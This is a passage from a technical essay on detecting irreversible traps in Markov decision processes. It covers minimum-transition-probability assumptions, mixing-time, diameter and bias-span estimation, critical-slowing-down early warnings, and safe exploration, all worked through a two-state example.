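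The assumption matters most for questions about the unlimited future. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a chain either reaches a goal or enters a pair of states, t and u, and seems to move between them forever. If the pair has no exit, the chance of ever reaching the goal is 1/2. A transition from u to the goal, however unlikely, would raise it to 1. If every possible transition has probability at least p_min = 0.01, a run that has visited both t and u about 500 times establishes with 99% confidence that the pair has no exit.

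Without any information about the chain, a statistical method can still estimate what happens within a fixed number of steps, such as the chance of reaching the goal in 1,000 steps. Daca and colleagues list what earlier methods needed for an unlimited number of steps:

- which transitions exist
- the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix
- p_min together with the number of states

Their own method needs only p_min, and it also covers long-run average reward.

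Daca and colleagues' method watches each simulated run for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting without leaving. Once every state in the set has had enough visits, the method concludes that the set is closed and stops the run. A run can pass through many such sets before it reaches one that is really closed, and the method could wrongly stop at any of them. On the ladder where the agent climbs with probability 1/3, keeping the error at one rung below 5% takes 8 visits to the highest rung reached so far, because the chance of no climb in 8 visits is 3.9%. But on a ladder with 20 rungs, the chance of stopping too early at some rung can reach about 55%. The method therefore requires more visits each time a new set appears.

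### What the assumption rules out

If the true q is 0.00001 and the learner assumes p_min = 0.01, it has a 99.7% chance of seeing 299 failures in a row and wrongly concluding that b is a trap, although the test is meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Lowering p_min to 0.00001 corrects this, but the learner then needs about 300,000 tries, and it would probably still make the same mistake if q were 0.0000001.

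Daca and colleagues call the assumption light because people often know a lower limit on the smallest transition probability. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and for a system described in the modelling language PRISM, a program can read the smallest probability from the description without building the whole state space. In both examples someone already knows how the system works. The assumption is much harder to justify for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, because nobody has seen the slow exits.

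The value of p_min also depends on how long a step is. An exit that opens once an hour on average has a probability of about 0.63 per step if a step lasts an hour, and about 0.0003 if it lasts a second. The first probability is above a p_min of 0.01 and the second is below it, although the physical system is the same.

In model checking, a researcher who wrongly concludes that a set is closed gets a wrong estimate but can start another simulation. In reinforcement learning, an agent that settles in b because it has wrongly ruled out an exit may stay there for good. TUCRL avoids this by ruling out exits only temporarily, but its regret keeps growing as a result.

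### Knowing that an exit exists

Sometimes the learner knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Ashok and colleagues call this the grey-box setting, and they call it the black-box setting when the learner knows only p_min. Strictly, their grey-box learner also knows how many next states each action has, and it identifies them by sampling until it has seen them all. In the grey-box setting, the learner can decide whether a set of states is closed without relying on statistics.

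This knowledge makes a large practical difference. Ashok and colleagues ran both versions of their algorithm for 30 minutes on 16 problems to estimate the chance of reaching a goal. The interval for this chance was narrower than 0.1 on all 16 problems in the grey-box setting, but on only 6 in the black-box setting, where 5 intervals still ran from 0 to 1. On a process with 272 states, the interval was 0.009 wide in the grey-box setting and 0.17 wide in the black-box setting. An older method with the same kind of guarantee would have needed 10³³⁸ steps on that process before it updated a single estimate.

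In the two-state model, a learner that knows the exit exists also knows from the start that an agent in b will reach g with probability 1, but it does not know how long that will take. After 1,000 failures, q could still be 0.001 or 0.000001, which give average waits of 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Without a lower limit on q, the average wait has no upper limit. The learner knows that the best gain from b is 1, but not whether it will earn any reward in its lifetime.

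Adding p_min = 0.01 limits the average wait to 100 steps in the two-state model, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of states. Suppose that every state has some path to the exit. The path needs at most S − 1 steps, and each has a probability of at least p_min, so the agent escapes within any S − 1 steps with probability at least p_min^(S−1). The average wait is therefore at most

$$\frac{S-1}{p_{\min}^{\,S-1}}.$$

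With 10 states and p_min = 0.01, the bound is 9 × 10¹⁸ steps. The average wait can come within a factor of ten of this. If escape requires nine consecutive successful steps, each with probability 0.01, and any failure sends the agent back to the start, the average wait is about 10¹⁸ steps.

The supplement to *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* uses a similar limit to decide how long a learner should follow a policy before its average reward is close to the long-run value. The printed limit has p_min to the power 2S in the numerator, but the argument works only if it is in the denominator. For the 10-rung ladder, which has 11 states and p_min = 1/3, the corrected limit is 2.3 × 10¹³ steps. The simple bound above gives about 590,000 steps, and the actual climb takes 6,108 steps on average.

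A learner that also knows the mixing time can do better than these worst cases. Ashok and colleagues describe an earlier method whose running time is polynomial in the mixing time. But the mixing time can be exponential in the size of the process, as with two joined ladders, and they consider it at least as hard to compute as the quantity the method is supposed to estimate.

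## Can mixing times and diameters be measured before the agent falls?

The record of an agent that has never left g contains no information about q. Up to the first fall, the record is the same list of visits to g, each with a reward of 1, whether the exit from b opens once in ten steps or never. The diameter and the uniform mixing time both depend on q, so nobody can calculate them from that record. A learner that also has data from b can estimate them, but the amount of data it needs grows at least in proportion to the quantity being estimated.

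### What the data look like before a fall

In the two-state model, an agent with entry probability p makes n steps without a fall with probability (1 − p)^n. As with failed escapes from b, n safe steps therefore put an upper limit of about 3/n on p with 95% confidence. But the harm from a given p depends on q. To be confident that a policy has a gain of at least 0.9, a learner must establish that p is at most q/9, which takes about 27/q safe steps, or 27,000 if q is 0.001 and 27 million if q is one in a million. A learner that has never been in b can't tell which number applies.

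Most systems have more than one good state. Suppose the good region has an inner and an outer room. From the inner room, the agent moves to the outer one half of the time and otherwise stays. From the outer room, it goes back with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.498 and falls into b with probability 0.002. If we start many agents and count only those that have not fallen, then after two steps 50.05% of them are in the inner room and 49.95% in the outer one, and these shares stay the same to two decimal places from then on. Probabilists call this stable distribution among the survivors quasi-stationary.

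From then on, about 0.1% of the survivors fall at each step, so the time to the fall is memoryless. An agent that has survived 5,000 steps has a 63% chance of falling within the next 1,000, the same as one that has survived ten. This time is close to exponential, with an average of 1,001 steps. The same pattern appears whenever agents spread out over the good region much faster than they fall. If they spread out slowly, the risk per step can keep changing for a long time.

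To check whether a run has settled, analysts compare its two halves, compare runs with different starting points, or measure how strongly the present position predicts later ones. In the example with two rooms, a run of 500 steps has a 61% chance of containing no fall, and such a run passes all of these checks. The agent spends about half of its time in each room in both halves of the run, agents that started in different rooms become indistinguishable almost at once, and the average reward is exactly 1. The checks correctly show that the agent has mixed between the two rooms, but they test for convergence to the quasi-stationary distribution. If q = 0, the true stationary distribution puts all its weight on b, and only a comparison with a run that started in b would reveal the difference.

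Early rewards can also favour the wrong policy. Tuynman and colleagues describe a process with two states in which the agent's actions affect its rewards but not where it goes. In one example, the agent leaves the first state with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.0005. One policy receives a reward of 1 per step in the first state, and the other receives 1 per step in the second. Their gains are 1/3 and 2/3, but if the agent starts in the first state, the worse policy has collected more reward on average for about the first 2,600 steps. Making the transitions rarer can keep the worse policy ahead for any number of steps, so the numbers of states and actions alone aren't enough to determine how long a test must be.

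### Estimating a mixing time from one run

In *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) gave the first procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run without prior knowledge of the chain's constants. They assumed that the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from x to y as often as from y to x. Every two-state chain with positive p and q is reversible.

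Their method estimates the spectral gap γ⋆, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than 1. (It is unrelated to the discount factor γ.) The inverse of the gap, the relaxation time, limits the mixing time from both sides:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma_\star}-1\Big)\ln 2\;\le\; t_{mix}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma_\star}\,\ln\frac{4}{\mu_{\min}},$$

where μ_min is again the smallest stationary probability. The learner counts how often each transition occurs, builds a symmetric matrix from the counts and computes its eigenvalues. Up to logarithmic factors, a run of order 1/(μ_min γ⋆³) steps is enough to get the gap right within a constant factor.

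Levin and Peres (2016), in *Estimating the Spectral Gap of a Reversible Markov Chain*, reduced the number of steps required to 1/(μ_min γ⋆). A slow chain has a gap close to zero, so even a small error in the estimate can be larger than the gap itself. Skipping steps widens the gap, so they look at every second step of the run, then every fourth, and so on, until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31. They then convert that estimate back to the gap of the original chain. For the random policy with p = q = 0.001, the gap is 0.002, but it is 0.40 if the learner keeps only every 256th step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement for this chain drops from 250 million steps to 1,000. However, the constant in their proof is not small. It is 23,232 times another constant that they leave unspecified.

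In the two-state chain, γ⋆ is p + q as long as p + q is at most 1, and μ_min is the smaller of p and q divided by p + q. Their product is simply the smaller of p and q, so the required run length is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\gamma_\star}=\frac{1}{\min(p,q)},$$

which is the longer of the two hitting times. Under the risky policy, a learner therefore needs a run of about 1/q steps to estimate a mixing time that never exceeds 14.

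For chains that are not reversible, the gap no longer controls the mixing time in this way. Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, uses the distance $\bar d(s)$ between two copies of the chain after s steps, from the worst pair of starting states. He defines

$$c=\max_{s\ge 1}\frac{1-\bar d(s)}{s}$$

and proves that the mixing time lies between 0.5/c and 2.39/c. For the risky policy with q = 0.001, c is 0.101, which places the mixing time between 5 and 24 steps. The true value is 13. With S states, a run of order S·t_mix²/μ_min steps is enough to estimate the mixing time within a factor of 3, up to logarithms.

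| Policy | t_mix | Steps needed, reversible chains | Steps needed, Wolfer's general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, q = 0.001 | 13 | 1,000 | 34,000 |
| Risky, q = 0.000001 | 14 | 1,000,000 | 39 million |
| Random, p = q = 0.001 | 347 | 1,000 | 480,000 |
| Safe, q = 0.001 | 1,386 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The figures leave out constants and logarithms. The safe policy has no guarantee because an agent that always stays never returns to b after leaving it, so μ_min is zero.

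Wolfer and Kontorovich have since shown that a run of order t_mix/μ_min steps is also enough for general chains, according to *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2026). But their method estimates a substitute for the relaxation time, which can differ from the mixing time by a factor that grows with the size of the chain.

### Why a shorter run is not enough

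Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in a longer paper with the same title as the 2015 one, show that any method needs a run of at least order 1/μ_min to estimate the gap, even for chains with two states. For example, suppose that in each of two chains the agent starts in g and falls with probability 0.001 per step. It escapes from b with probability 0.5 in one chain and 0.9 in the other, so the gaps are 0.501 and 0.901. A run of 250 steps has a 78% chance of containing no fall in either chain. Any estimate from such a run is off by at least 0.2 for one of the chains.

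Hsu and colleagues also prove that some chains with S states require a run of order S·log(S)/γ⋆, even if no state is much rarer than the others. The run must then be longer than the relaxation time. For the random policy with p = q = 0.001, a run as long as the mixing time, 347 steps, has a 71% chance of containing no move between g and b. A learner that accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 16,000 steps to tell this chain from one with p = q = 0.002, whose mixing time is 173 steps.

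An estimate for a state that the agent has never visited depends on a convention. Hsu and colleagues' formula divides by the share of time spent in each state, so it fails if the run misses a listed state. In that case they set the gap to zero, which makes the relaxation time infinite. Wolfer's confidence interval also fails, and he suggests adding a small number to the count of every transition. In the two-state model, this gives b an estimated escape probability of 1/2 before the first fall, whatever the true q is. If the analyst doesn't know that b exists, the estimated chain has one state and a mixing time of zero.

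### An average that leaves out rare states

The mixing time depends on the worst starting state, which an agent may almost never be in. The average mixing time weights each starting state by its stationary probability instead. If μ is the stationary distribution, it is the first time at which

$$\beta(t)=\sum_x \mu(x)\,\|P^t(x,\cdot)-\mu\|_{TV}$$

is at most a chosen threshold ξ. For the two-state chain, Wolfer and Alquier compute

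$$\beta(t)=\frac{2pq}{(p+q)^2}\,|1-p-q|^t .$$

Under the safe policy, b has a stationary probability of zero, so β(t) is 0 from the start and the average mixing time is as short as it can be, even though the ordinary mixing time is 1.39/q. The average mixing time is equally short under any policy that gives one of the two states less than about 15% of the long-run weight, because β(t) is then below 1/4 at every t. The risky policy is one of these, with g as the rare state.

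A stricter threshold makes the trap detectable again. Suppose p is 0.00001 and q is 0.001, so the agent spends about 1% of its time in b. The average mixing time is minimal at ξ = 1/4 but is 667 steps at ξ = 0.01. An analyst can detect a near-trap with this measure only by choosing a threshold below about twice the share of time the agent spends there, which requires knowing roughly how rare the falls are.

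Wolfer and Alquier recommend the average mixing time because it is easier to estimate and still limits how far an average over a long run can stray from its long-run value. For a chain with S states, they need a run of order S²·t_mix/ξ², up to logarithms, a bound that does not include μ_min. If p is one in a billion and q is 0.001, this gives about 89,000 steps at ξ = 1/4, compared with a billion for the ordinary mixing time. But the estimate at ξ = 1/4 contains no information about b. A threshold of one in a million would reveal the trap, but it requires 5.5 × 10¹⁵ steps. Before the first fall, their estimator gives β(t) = 0 for every t, which is close to the true value but does not reveal the trap.

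These guarantees assume that the run starts from the stationary distribution. Starting in g approximates this only if the agent is almost never in b. Wolfer and Alquier show that, for a start in g, the chance of a large error is at most the square root of its value for a stationary start, multiplied by one over the square root of g's stationary probability. Under the risky policy that multiplier is 10 at q = 0.001 and 316 at q = 0.000001, so the guarantee weakens as q shrinks.

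### Two chains that differ by a biased coin

The run that Wolfer and Alquier require is proportional to the ordinary mixing time, although they are estimating the average one. Judd and Esposito (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, prove that in general this factor is unavoidable. They look for an estimate that is correct up to a relative tolerance ε in the threshold ξ, and show that some chains require a run of order

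$$\frac{t_{mix}}{(\xi\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The proof uses a chain whose state is a row of k signs, each plus or minus. At every step, the chain removes the oldest sign and adds a copy of it at the other end, flipping the copy if a slightly biased coin lands heads. Before k steps, part of the original row is still there, so the chain has not mixed. After k steps, every sign has been copied once, with a possible flip, and the row is only slightly correlated with the starting state, by an amount the bias determines.

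Judd and Esposito choose two biases so that β(k) is just below the threshold in one chain and just above it in the other, which makes the average mixing time k in the first chain and longer in the second. Each sign is only slightly correlated with its original value, but the k small correlations add up, so a difference between the biases of order ξε/√k is enough to separate the two chains. Each step of a run shows one coin toss, and a learner needs on the order of k/(ξε)² tosses to detect a difference of that size, where k is about the mixing time.

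The constant in this bound is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the bound shows how the required number of steps grows but doesn't give a useful estimate of it. Judd and Esposito also study a two-region chain that is closer to the running example and gives a better constant. The chain stays in the same state until it jumps to the other region, which happens on average once every R steps. A learner gets new information only from these jumps, and a run of R steps has a 37% chance of containing none. With ξ = 1/20, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, the run must be at least 12 times as long as the mixing time. The lower bounds apply to specially constructed chains, and Judd and Esposito leave open what happens when a run does not start from the stationary distribution.

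### Estimating the bias span

Tuynman and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate the bias span H, even with a simulator, is not bounded by any function of S, A and H.

The example has three states. In state 1 the agent can stay for an average reward of 1/2 per step, and in state 2 for an average reward of R. Moving between states earns nothing. From states 2 and 3 the agent can move to state 1 in one step. From state 3 it can also try to reach state 2, which succeeds with a small probability, say 0.001. The only way out of state 1 leads to state 3.

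If R is 0.49, the best policy is to settle in state 1. An agent in either of the other states gets there in one step and misses a reward of 1/2, so H = 1/2. If R is 0.51, the best policy is to settle in state 2. An agent in state 1 must go to state 3 and try 1,000 times on average to reach state 2, missing a reward of 0.51 at each step, so H is about 510.

To estimate H, the learner must therefore find out whether R is above or below 1/2. Each reward is randomly 0 or 1, so it takes about 6,800 samples to tell 0.49 from 0.51 with 95% confidence, and about 68 million to tell 0.4999 from 0.5001. As R approaches 1/2 from below, the number of samples grows without limit, while S = 3, A = 2 and H = 1/2 stay the same. The theorem also holds for a slightly modified version in which every policy can get from any state to any other.

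H jumps in this example because it depends on which policy is optimal. The diameter doesn't depend on the rewards and is 1,001 on both sides of R = 1/2.

### Estimating the diameter

Tuynman and colleagues adapt a procedure by Tarbouriech and colleagues that estimates the diameter with a simulator. It starts with a guess W and works in rounds:

1. Sample every state-action pair until, with high confidence, the summed error in its estimated transition probabilities is at most 1/(4W).
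2. For each pair of states, compute the shortest expected travel time in the most favourable process that fits the data.
3. If the longest of these times is above W, double W and start another round. Otherwise stop.

With high probability, the final estimate is between D and 4D. This takes on the order of D²(S + log(1/δ)) samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the permitted chance of error. The factor D² appears because a trip takes up to D steps, so an error of 1/D at each step changes the travel time by a constant factor. The error after N samples is of order 1/√N, so N must be of order D².

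In the two-state model at q = 0.001, with δ = 0.05 and all constants included, the procedure needs about 200 million samples of each pair. A learner that samples b only 12,000 times and counts the escapes has a 98% chance of estimating 1/q within the same factor of 4. The procedure needs so many more samples because it allows for the same error in every transition probability, while the frequency of a rare event varies much less than that of a coin toss. The direct count still takes 12/q samples, so the number it needs also grows in proportion to D.

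Once the learner has an upper limit on D, it can use it in place of H in Zurek and Chen's algorithm. The whole method then needs

$$\frac{SAD}{\varepsilon^2}+S^2AD^2$$

samples, up to logarithms, to find a policy within ε of the best gain. At q = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, the search for a good policy accounts for 400,000 samples and the measurement of D for 8 million. Only for ε below about 0.02 does the search cost more than the measurement.

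Without a simulator, the agent has to make the trips itself. Tuynman and colleagues cite an online procedure that needs on the order of D³SA steps for the same accuracy. At q = 0.001 that is 4 billion steps, or 127 years at one step per second, and the agent has to fall into b many times to collect the data.

These guarantees assume that D is finite. If q = 0, the procedure with the simulator never ends under its stopping rule. The most favourable process, like UCRL2's optimistic model, always contains an escape from b, here with a probability of about 1/(8W). The travel time from b to g in that process is therefore always several times W, so the learner keeps doubling W, and each round takes about four times as many samples as the one before.

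Stopping the procedure early still gives a valid lower bound on the diameter. After 200 million samples of each pair without an escape, that bound is about 2,000, whereas the simple 3/m rule for failed escapes gives about 70 million. At q = 0, the online version cannot reach even that point unless the agent has already sampled g often enough, because all data after the first fall come from b.

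## Do lengthening recovery times warn of a coming point of no return?

Lengthening recovery times can warn of a trap, but only if its exit closes gradually and the agent keeps falling in while it closes. So far q has been fixed, so there was no change to warn of. Now suppose q changes with each fall, as it might if each one damaged the delivery robot a little more.

### Three ways an exit can close

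The table gives the average number of steps an agent needs to get from b back to g. In every case q starts at 0.1, then either halves at each fall, drops to zero in ten equal steps, or stays at 0.1 for ten falls and then drops straight to zero.

| Fall | q halves | q drops in equal steps | q drops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 14 | 10 |
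| 5 | 160 | 17 | 10 |
| 6 | 320 | 20 | 10 |
| 7 | 640 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 33 | 10 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 100 | 10 |
| 11 | 10,240 | never | never |

When q halves, it never reaches zero, so the point of no return depends on how long the agent will run. The first nine recoveries take 5,110 steps in total on average, and the tenth takes another 5,120. An agent with 10,000 steps left can therefore expect to get out of b about nine times.

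When q drops in equal steps, the average recovery time only doubles over the first six falls, although the exit is half closed by then. It then grows fivefold over the next four. When q drops all at once, the first ten recoveries contain no warning.

### How noisy the signal is

The standard deviation of the waiting time in b is about equal to its mean, so a single long recovery is weak evidence that q has changed. A recovery is more than twice as long as the one before it about a third of the time if q has not changed, and about half of the time if q has halved between them. Even when q has halved, the later recovery is shorter about a third of the time.

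Averaging over many recoveries reduces the noise. The logarithm of an average of n recoveries has a standard error of about 1/√n, so the difference between two such logarithms has a standard error of √(2/n). A doubling of the true average changes the logarithm by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{8}{(\ln 2)^2}\approx 17 .$$

The agent therefore needs about 17 recoveries at each level of q. These take 17/q steps at the old level and 34/q at the new one, or 51/q in total. If q starts at 0.1, the agent spends 510 steps in b without reward, and if q starts at 0.001, it spends 51,000. With 17 recoveries at each level, an agent that raises the alarm at two standard errors misses half of all doublings in recovery time. To catch nine out of ten, it needs about 45 recoveries at each level.

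If q changes at every fall, the agent gets only one recovery at each value of q, so it has to look for a trend. Suppose it fits a constant growth rate to its recovery times. If q halves at each fall, the estimated growth rate is on average about two standard errors above zero after five falls, which take 310 steps in b. An agent with 10,000 steps left still has time to change its behaviour. If q drops by equal amounts instead, the trend is that clear only after the tenth recovery, and the next fall is permanent.

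An agent that stops falling also stops measuring q, so if the exit closes over time instead of with each fall, it can close unnoticed while the agent stays in g.

### Slowing down before a tipping point

The most developed version of this test comes from ecology and climate science, where researchers look for signs that a fish stock, a lake or an ocean current is near a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts abruptly to a different state. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches such a threshold.

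They derive it in a model with one variable x, such as the size of a population:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2),\qquad c>0,\; x_1<x_2 .$$

The state x₁ is stable and x₂ is unstable. If a disturbance pushes x slightly away from x₁, x returns, but if it pushes x beyond x₂, x moves away for good. For a small displacement y from x₁, the equation is approximately

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-c\,(x_2-x_1)\,y .$$

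The displacement shrinks at the rate r = c(x₂ − x₁), so recovery takes time of order 1/r, just as escape from b takes 1/q steps. As outside conditions move x₁ and x₂ closer together, the safe margin shrinks and recovery slows, until r reaches zero when they meet.

Most systems are too large for anyone to push and time, but nature disturbs them constantly. If a random shock arrives after every interval Δt, the displacement follows

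$$y_{n+1}=\varphi\,y_n+\sigma\,\varepsilon_n,\qquad \varphi=e^{-r\Delta t},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2},$$

where σ is the size of the shocks and ε_n is a standard normal random number. The correlation between one observation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is φ. With Δt = 1, slowing r from 0.1 to 0.01 raises φ from 0.90 to 0.99 and makes the variance about nine times as large. An observer can therefore look for slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance without knowing the equation.

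Scheffer and colleagues cite evidence that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. They also cite recordings of brain activity whose variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. But they point out that a shift can come without a signal if a rare extreme event causes it, and that a signal can appear by chance or because the disturbances have changed.

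### Jumps without warning

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, show that whether warning signs appear depends on what causes the shift. They simulate a system with two stable states and random noise. In one run they slowly change a parameter until the system's current state disappears, and both variance and autocorrelation rise before the jump. In another they keep the parameter fixed and use stronger noise, until a chance fluctuation carries the system into the other state. Neither indicator rises in that run, because the system is no less stable just before the jump than it was earlier.

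They then examine a Greenland ice core that records the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They find no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before any of these events. The waiting times between events also fit an exponential distribution, like the waiting times for a fall in the two-state model. Ditlevsen and Johnsen conclude that noise caused the jumps and that they are barely predictable.

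They also object to warnings based on autocorrelation alone. In the one-variable model, the variance divided by the recovery time depends only on the size of the shocks. If the shocks stay the same, slower recovery must raise both variance and autocorrelation, so a rise in one without the other is not evidence of an approaching threshold.

### Missed crashes and false alarms

Even when a system is approaching a threshold, the indicators can be too noisy to use. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this on three data sets. For each data set, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, then simulated 500 records from each model. They counted how often a rising trend in variance distinguished the two kinds of record, and compared this with a likelihood test, which compares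 how probable a record is under each model.

| Data set | Observations | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Same, likelihood | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | Same, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record before a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

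For the water fleas and the ice core, the variance trend does no better than chance. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case because the simulated records satisfy the assumptions behind the indicators. Since the records are simulated, the likelihood test's perfect score on the ice core shows only that 121 observations are enough to separate the two fitted models, not that either model describes the real climate.

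In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed the growing list of exceptions and concluded that recovery does not slow before every abrupt shift and can slow without a shift following.

### Recent tests

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether critical slowing down can warn of collapse in honey bee colonies. In their models, a colony shrinks to nothing as the death rate of foraging bees rises to a critical value, and critical slowing down precedes the collapse. In simulations of 10,000 days, variance and autocorrelation gave a significant signal after about 1,600 days if they sampled more often than once every 100 days. In simulations of one year, no lasting signal appeared at any sampling rate.

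They also used temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy infestation of parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. They scored each indicator by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive above a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The simple average temperature scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.66. With only five hives in each group, however, the standard error under chance is about 0.19, so all of these scores are consistent with chance, and the experiment can't show that the average is a better indicator.

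A false alarm can also look more convincing than a true one. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) construct a two-variable system in which the variance rises about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, while every underlying decay rate stays the same. The cause is a change in how the variables amplify each other's disturbances. Conversely, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in some systems with several variables, the usual indicators emerge only very close to the threshold.

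*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) reports cases in which an observer can predict the tipping of one system but not of a second system driven by the first. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, argues that detecting a loss of stability may have little predictive value in a climate with many alternative states, because there is more than one state the system could move to.

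Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list what the standard method assumes:

- The system passes slowly through a threshold at which its current state loses stability.
- The noise is simple and weak.
- The data are good and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate.
- The outside pressure changes slowly and in a consistent direction, close enough to the threshold for a simple model to apply.

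They also argue that a warning needs a time limit, since nobody can check a prediction without one, and that its value depends on how much reward is lost to a false alarm. A warning is useful only if the risky action gives more reward than the protective one. In the two-state model, staying in g gives as much reward as the risky action, so there is no need for a warning.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

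The two-state model and the one-variable model share some mathematics. Suppose an observer records the reward at each step, which is 1 in g and 0 in b. Over a long run with fixed p and q, the record has

$$\text{autocorrelation}=1-p-q,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{pq}{(p+q)^2}.$$

The autocorrelation is the second eigenvalue of the chain, which plays the same role as φ. Whether the indicators rise as the exit closes depends on how often the agent falls:

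| Escape probability q | Autocorrelation, p = 0.1 | Variance, p = 0.1 | Autocorrelation, p = 0.00001 | Variance, p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.083 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0098 | 0.999 | 0.0098 |

The analogy holds when falls are rare and the agent usually gets out quickly. At p = 0.00001, autocorrelation and variance both rise as q shrinks, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. But the agent falls only once every 100,000 steps on average, so observing 17 recoveries at one level of q takes about 1.7 million steps. At p = 0.1, the autocorrelation levels off at 0.9 and the variance drops, because the agent soon spends nearly all its time in b.

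The agent's own choices can also produce a false alarm. If q stays at 0.1 and the agent becomes more careful, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01, the autocorrelation rises from 0.80 to 0.89. It rises by the same amount if p stays at 0.1 and q drops to 0.01. A lake or a fish stock has no policy to confuse with a change in the environment, although a change in the weather can have a similar effect.

The analogy with critical slowing down fails for an agent that has not yet fallen into b. In critical slowing down, the system is in the state that loses stability, so small disturbances reveal the change. Scheffer and colleagues note that a test push can be small enough to carry no risk. In the two-state model, the change is in the exit from b, so an agent that has only been in g has no record of it.

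Critical slowing down can reveal a rising chance of falling. Suppose g were a row of positions with an edge at one end, and some force pulled the agent back from the edge. If the pull weakened, the agent would recover more slowly from each nudge, and an observer could see this before the first fall. The slower recovery would warn about p but give no information about q. It would also give no warning of a fall caused by a single deliberate action, which resembles a sudden external shock.

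Chekroun and Lucarini make a similar distinction for systems with several stable states, where recovery within a state and escape from it depend on different quantities. In their one-variable example, the rate of recovery shrinks with the square root of the distance to the threshold, while the barrier to escape shrinks with that distance to the power 3/2. If the distance drops to a quarter, recovery takes twice as long but the barrier is only an eighth as high. The average time to escape grows roughly exponentially with the barrier divided by the noise level. If that ratio starts at 16 and the noise stays the same, the lower barrier reduces it to 2 and makes escape about a million times faster, even though recovery takes only twice as long.

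### Estimating the way back before acting

Before the agent acts, some methods check whether it could get back, rather than waiting for a warning. They need information about the trap from a source other than the agent's own record in g.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, take it from a prior belief, a probability distribution β over the possible transition probabilities P. The agent explores from a home state s₀ until someone recalls it at a random time T. An exploration policy π is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r for which

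$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s_0}\Big[\Pr{}^{\pi_r}\big(\text{reach } s_0\mid s_T\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

In the two-state model with g as the home state, suppose the agent believes that q is either 0 or 0.00001, each with probability 1/2, and that the recall has a 1% chance of coming at each step. If q = 0, an agent that always takes the risky action has only a 9% chance of still being in g at the recall. If q = 0.00001, it always gets back eventually. Its overall probability of return is therefore about 55%, which fails a 90% safety level. An agent that always stays has a return probability of 1.

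The same return policy has to work for every process the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with a state from which the way back is either up or left, with equal probability. A safe way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which direction it is, so entering that state is dangerous.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the average transition probabilities and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. This bound can be very cautious. In the example above, the true probability of return from b is 1/2, but the bound is 0.

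The definition sets no time limit on the agent's return. If the agent is certain that q is one in a trillion, the return probability from b is 1 and every policy is safe. If the agent had to return within m steps, that probability would be nearly zero unless m were close to a trillion or larger. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) also sets no time limit, and its proof shows only that the agent can return with a probability above zero.

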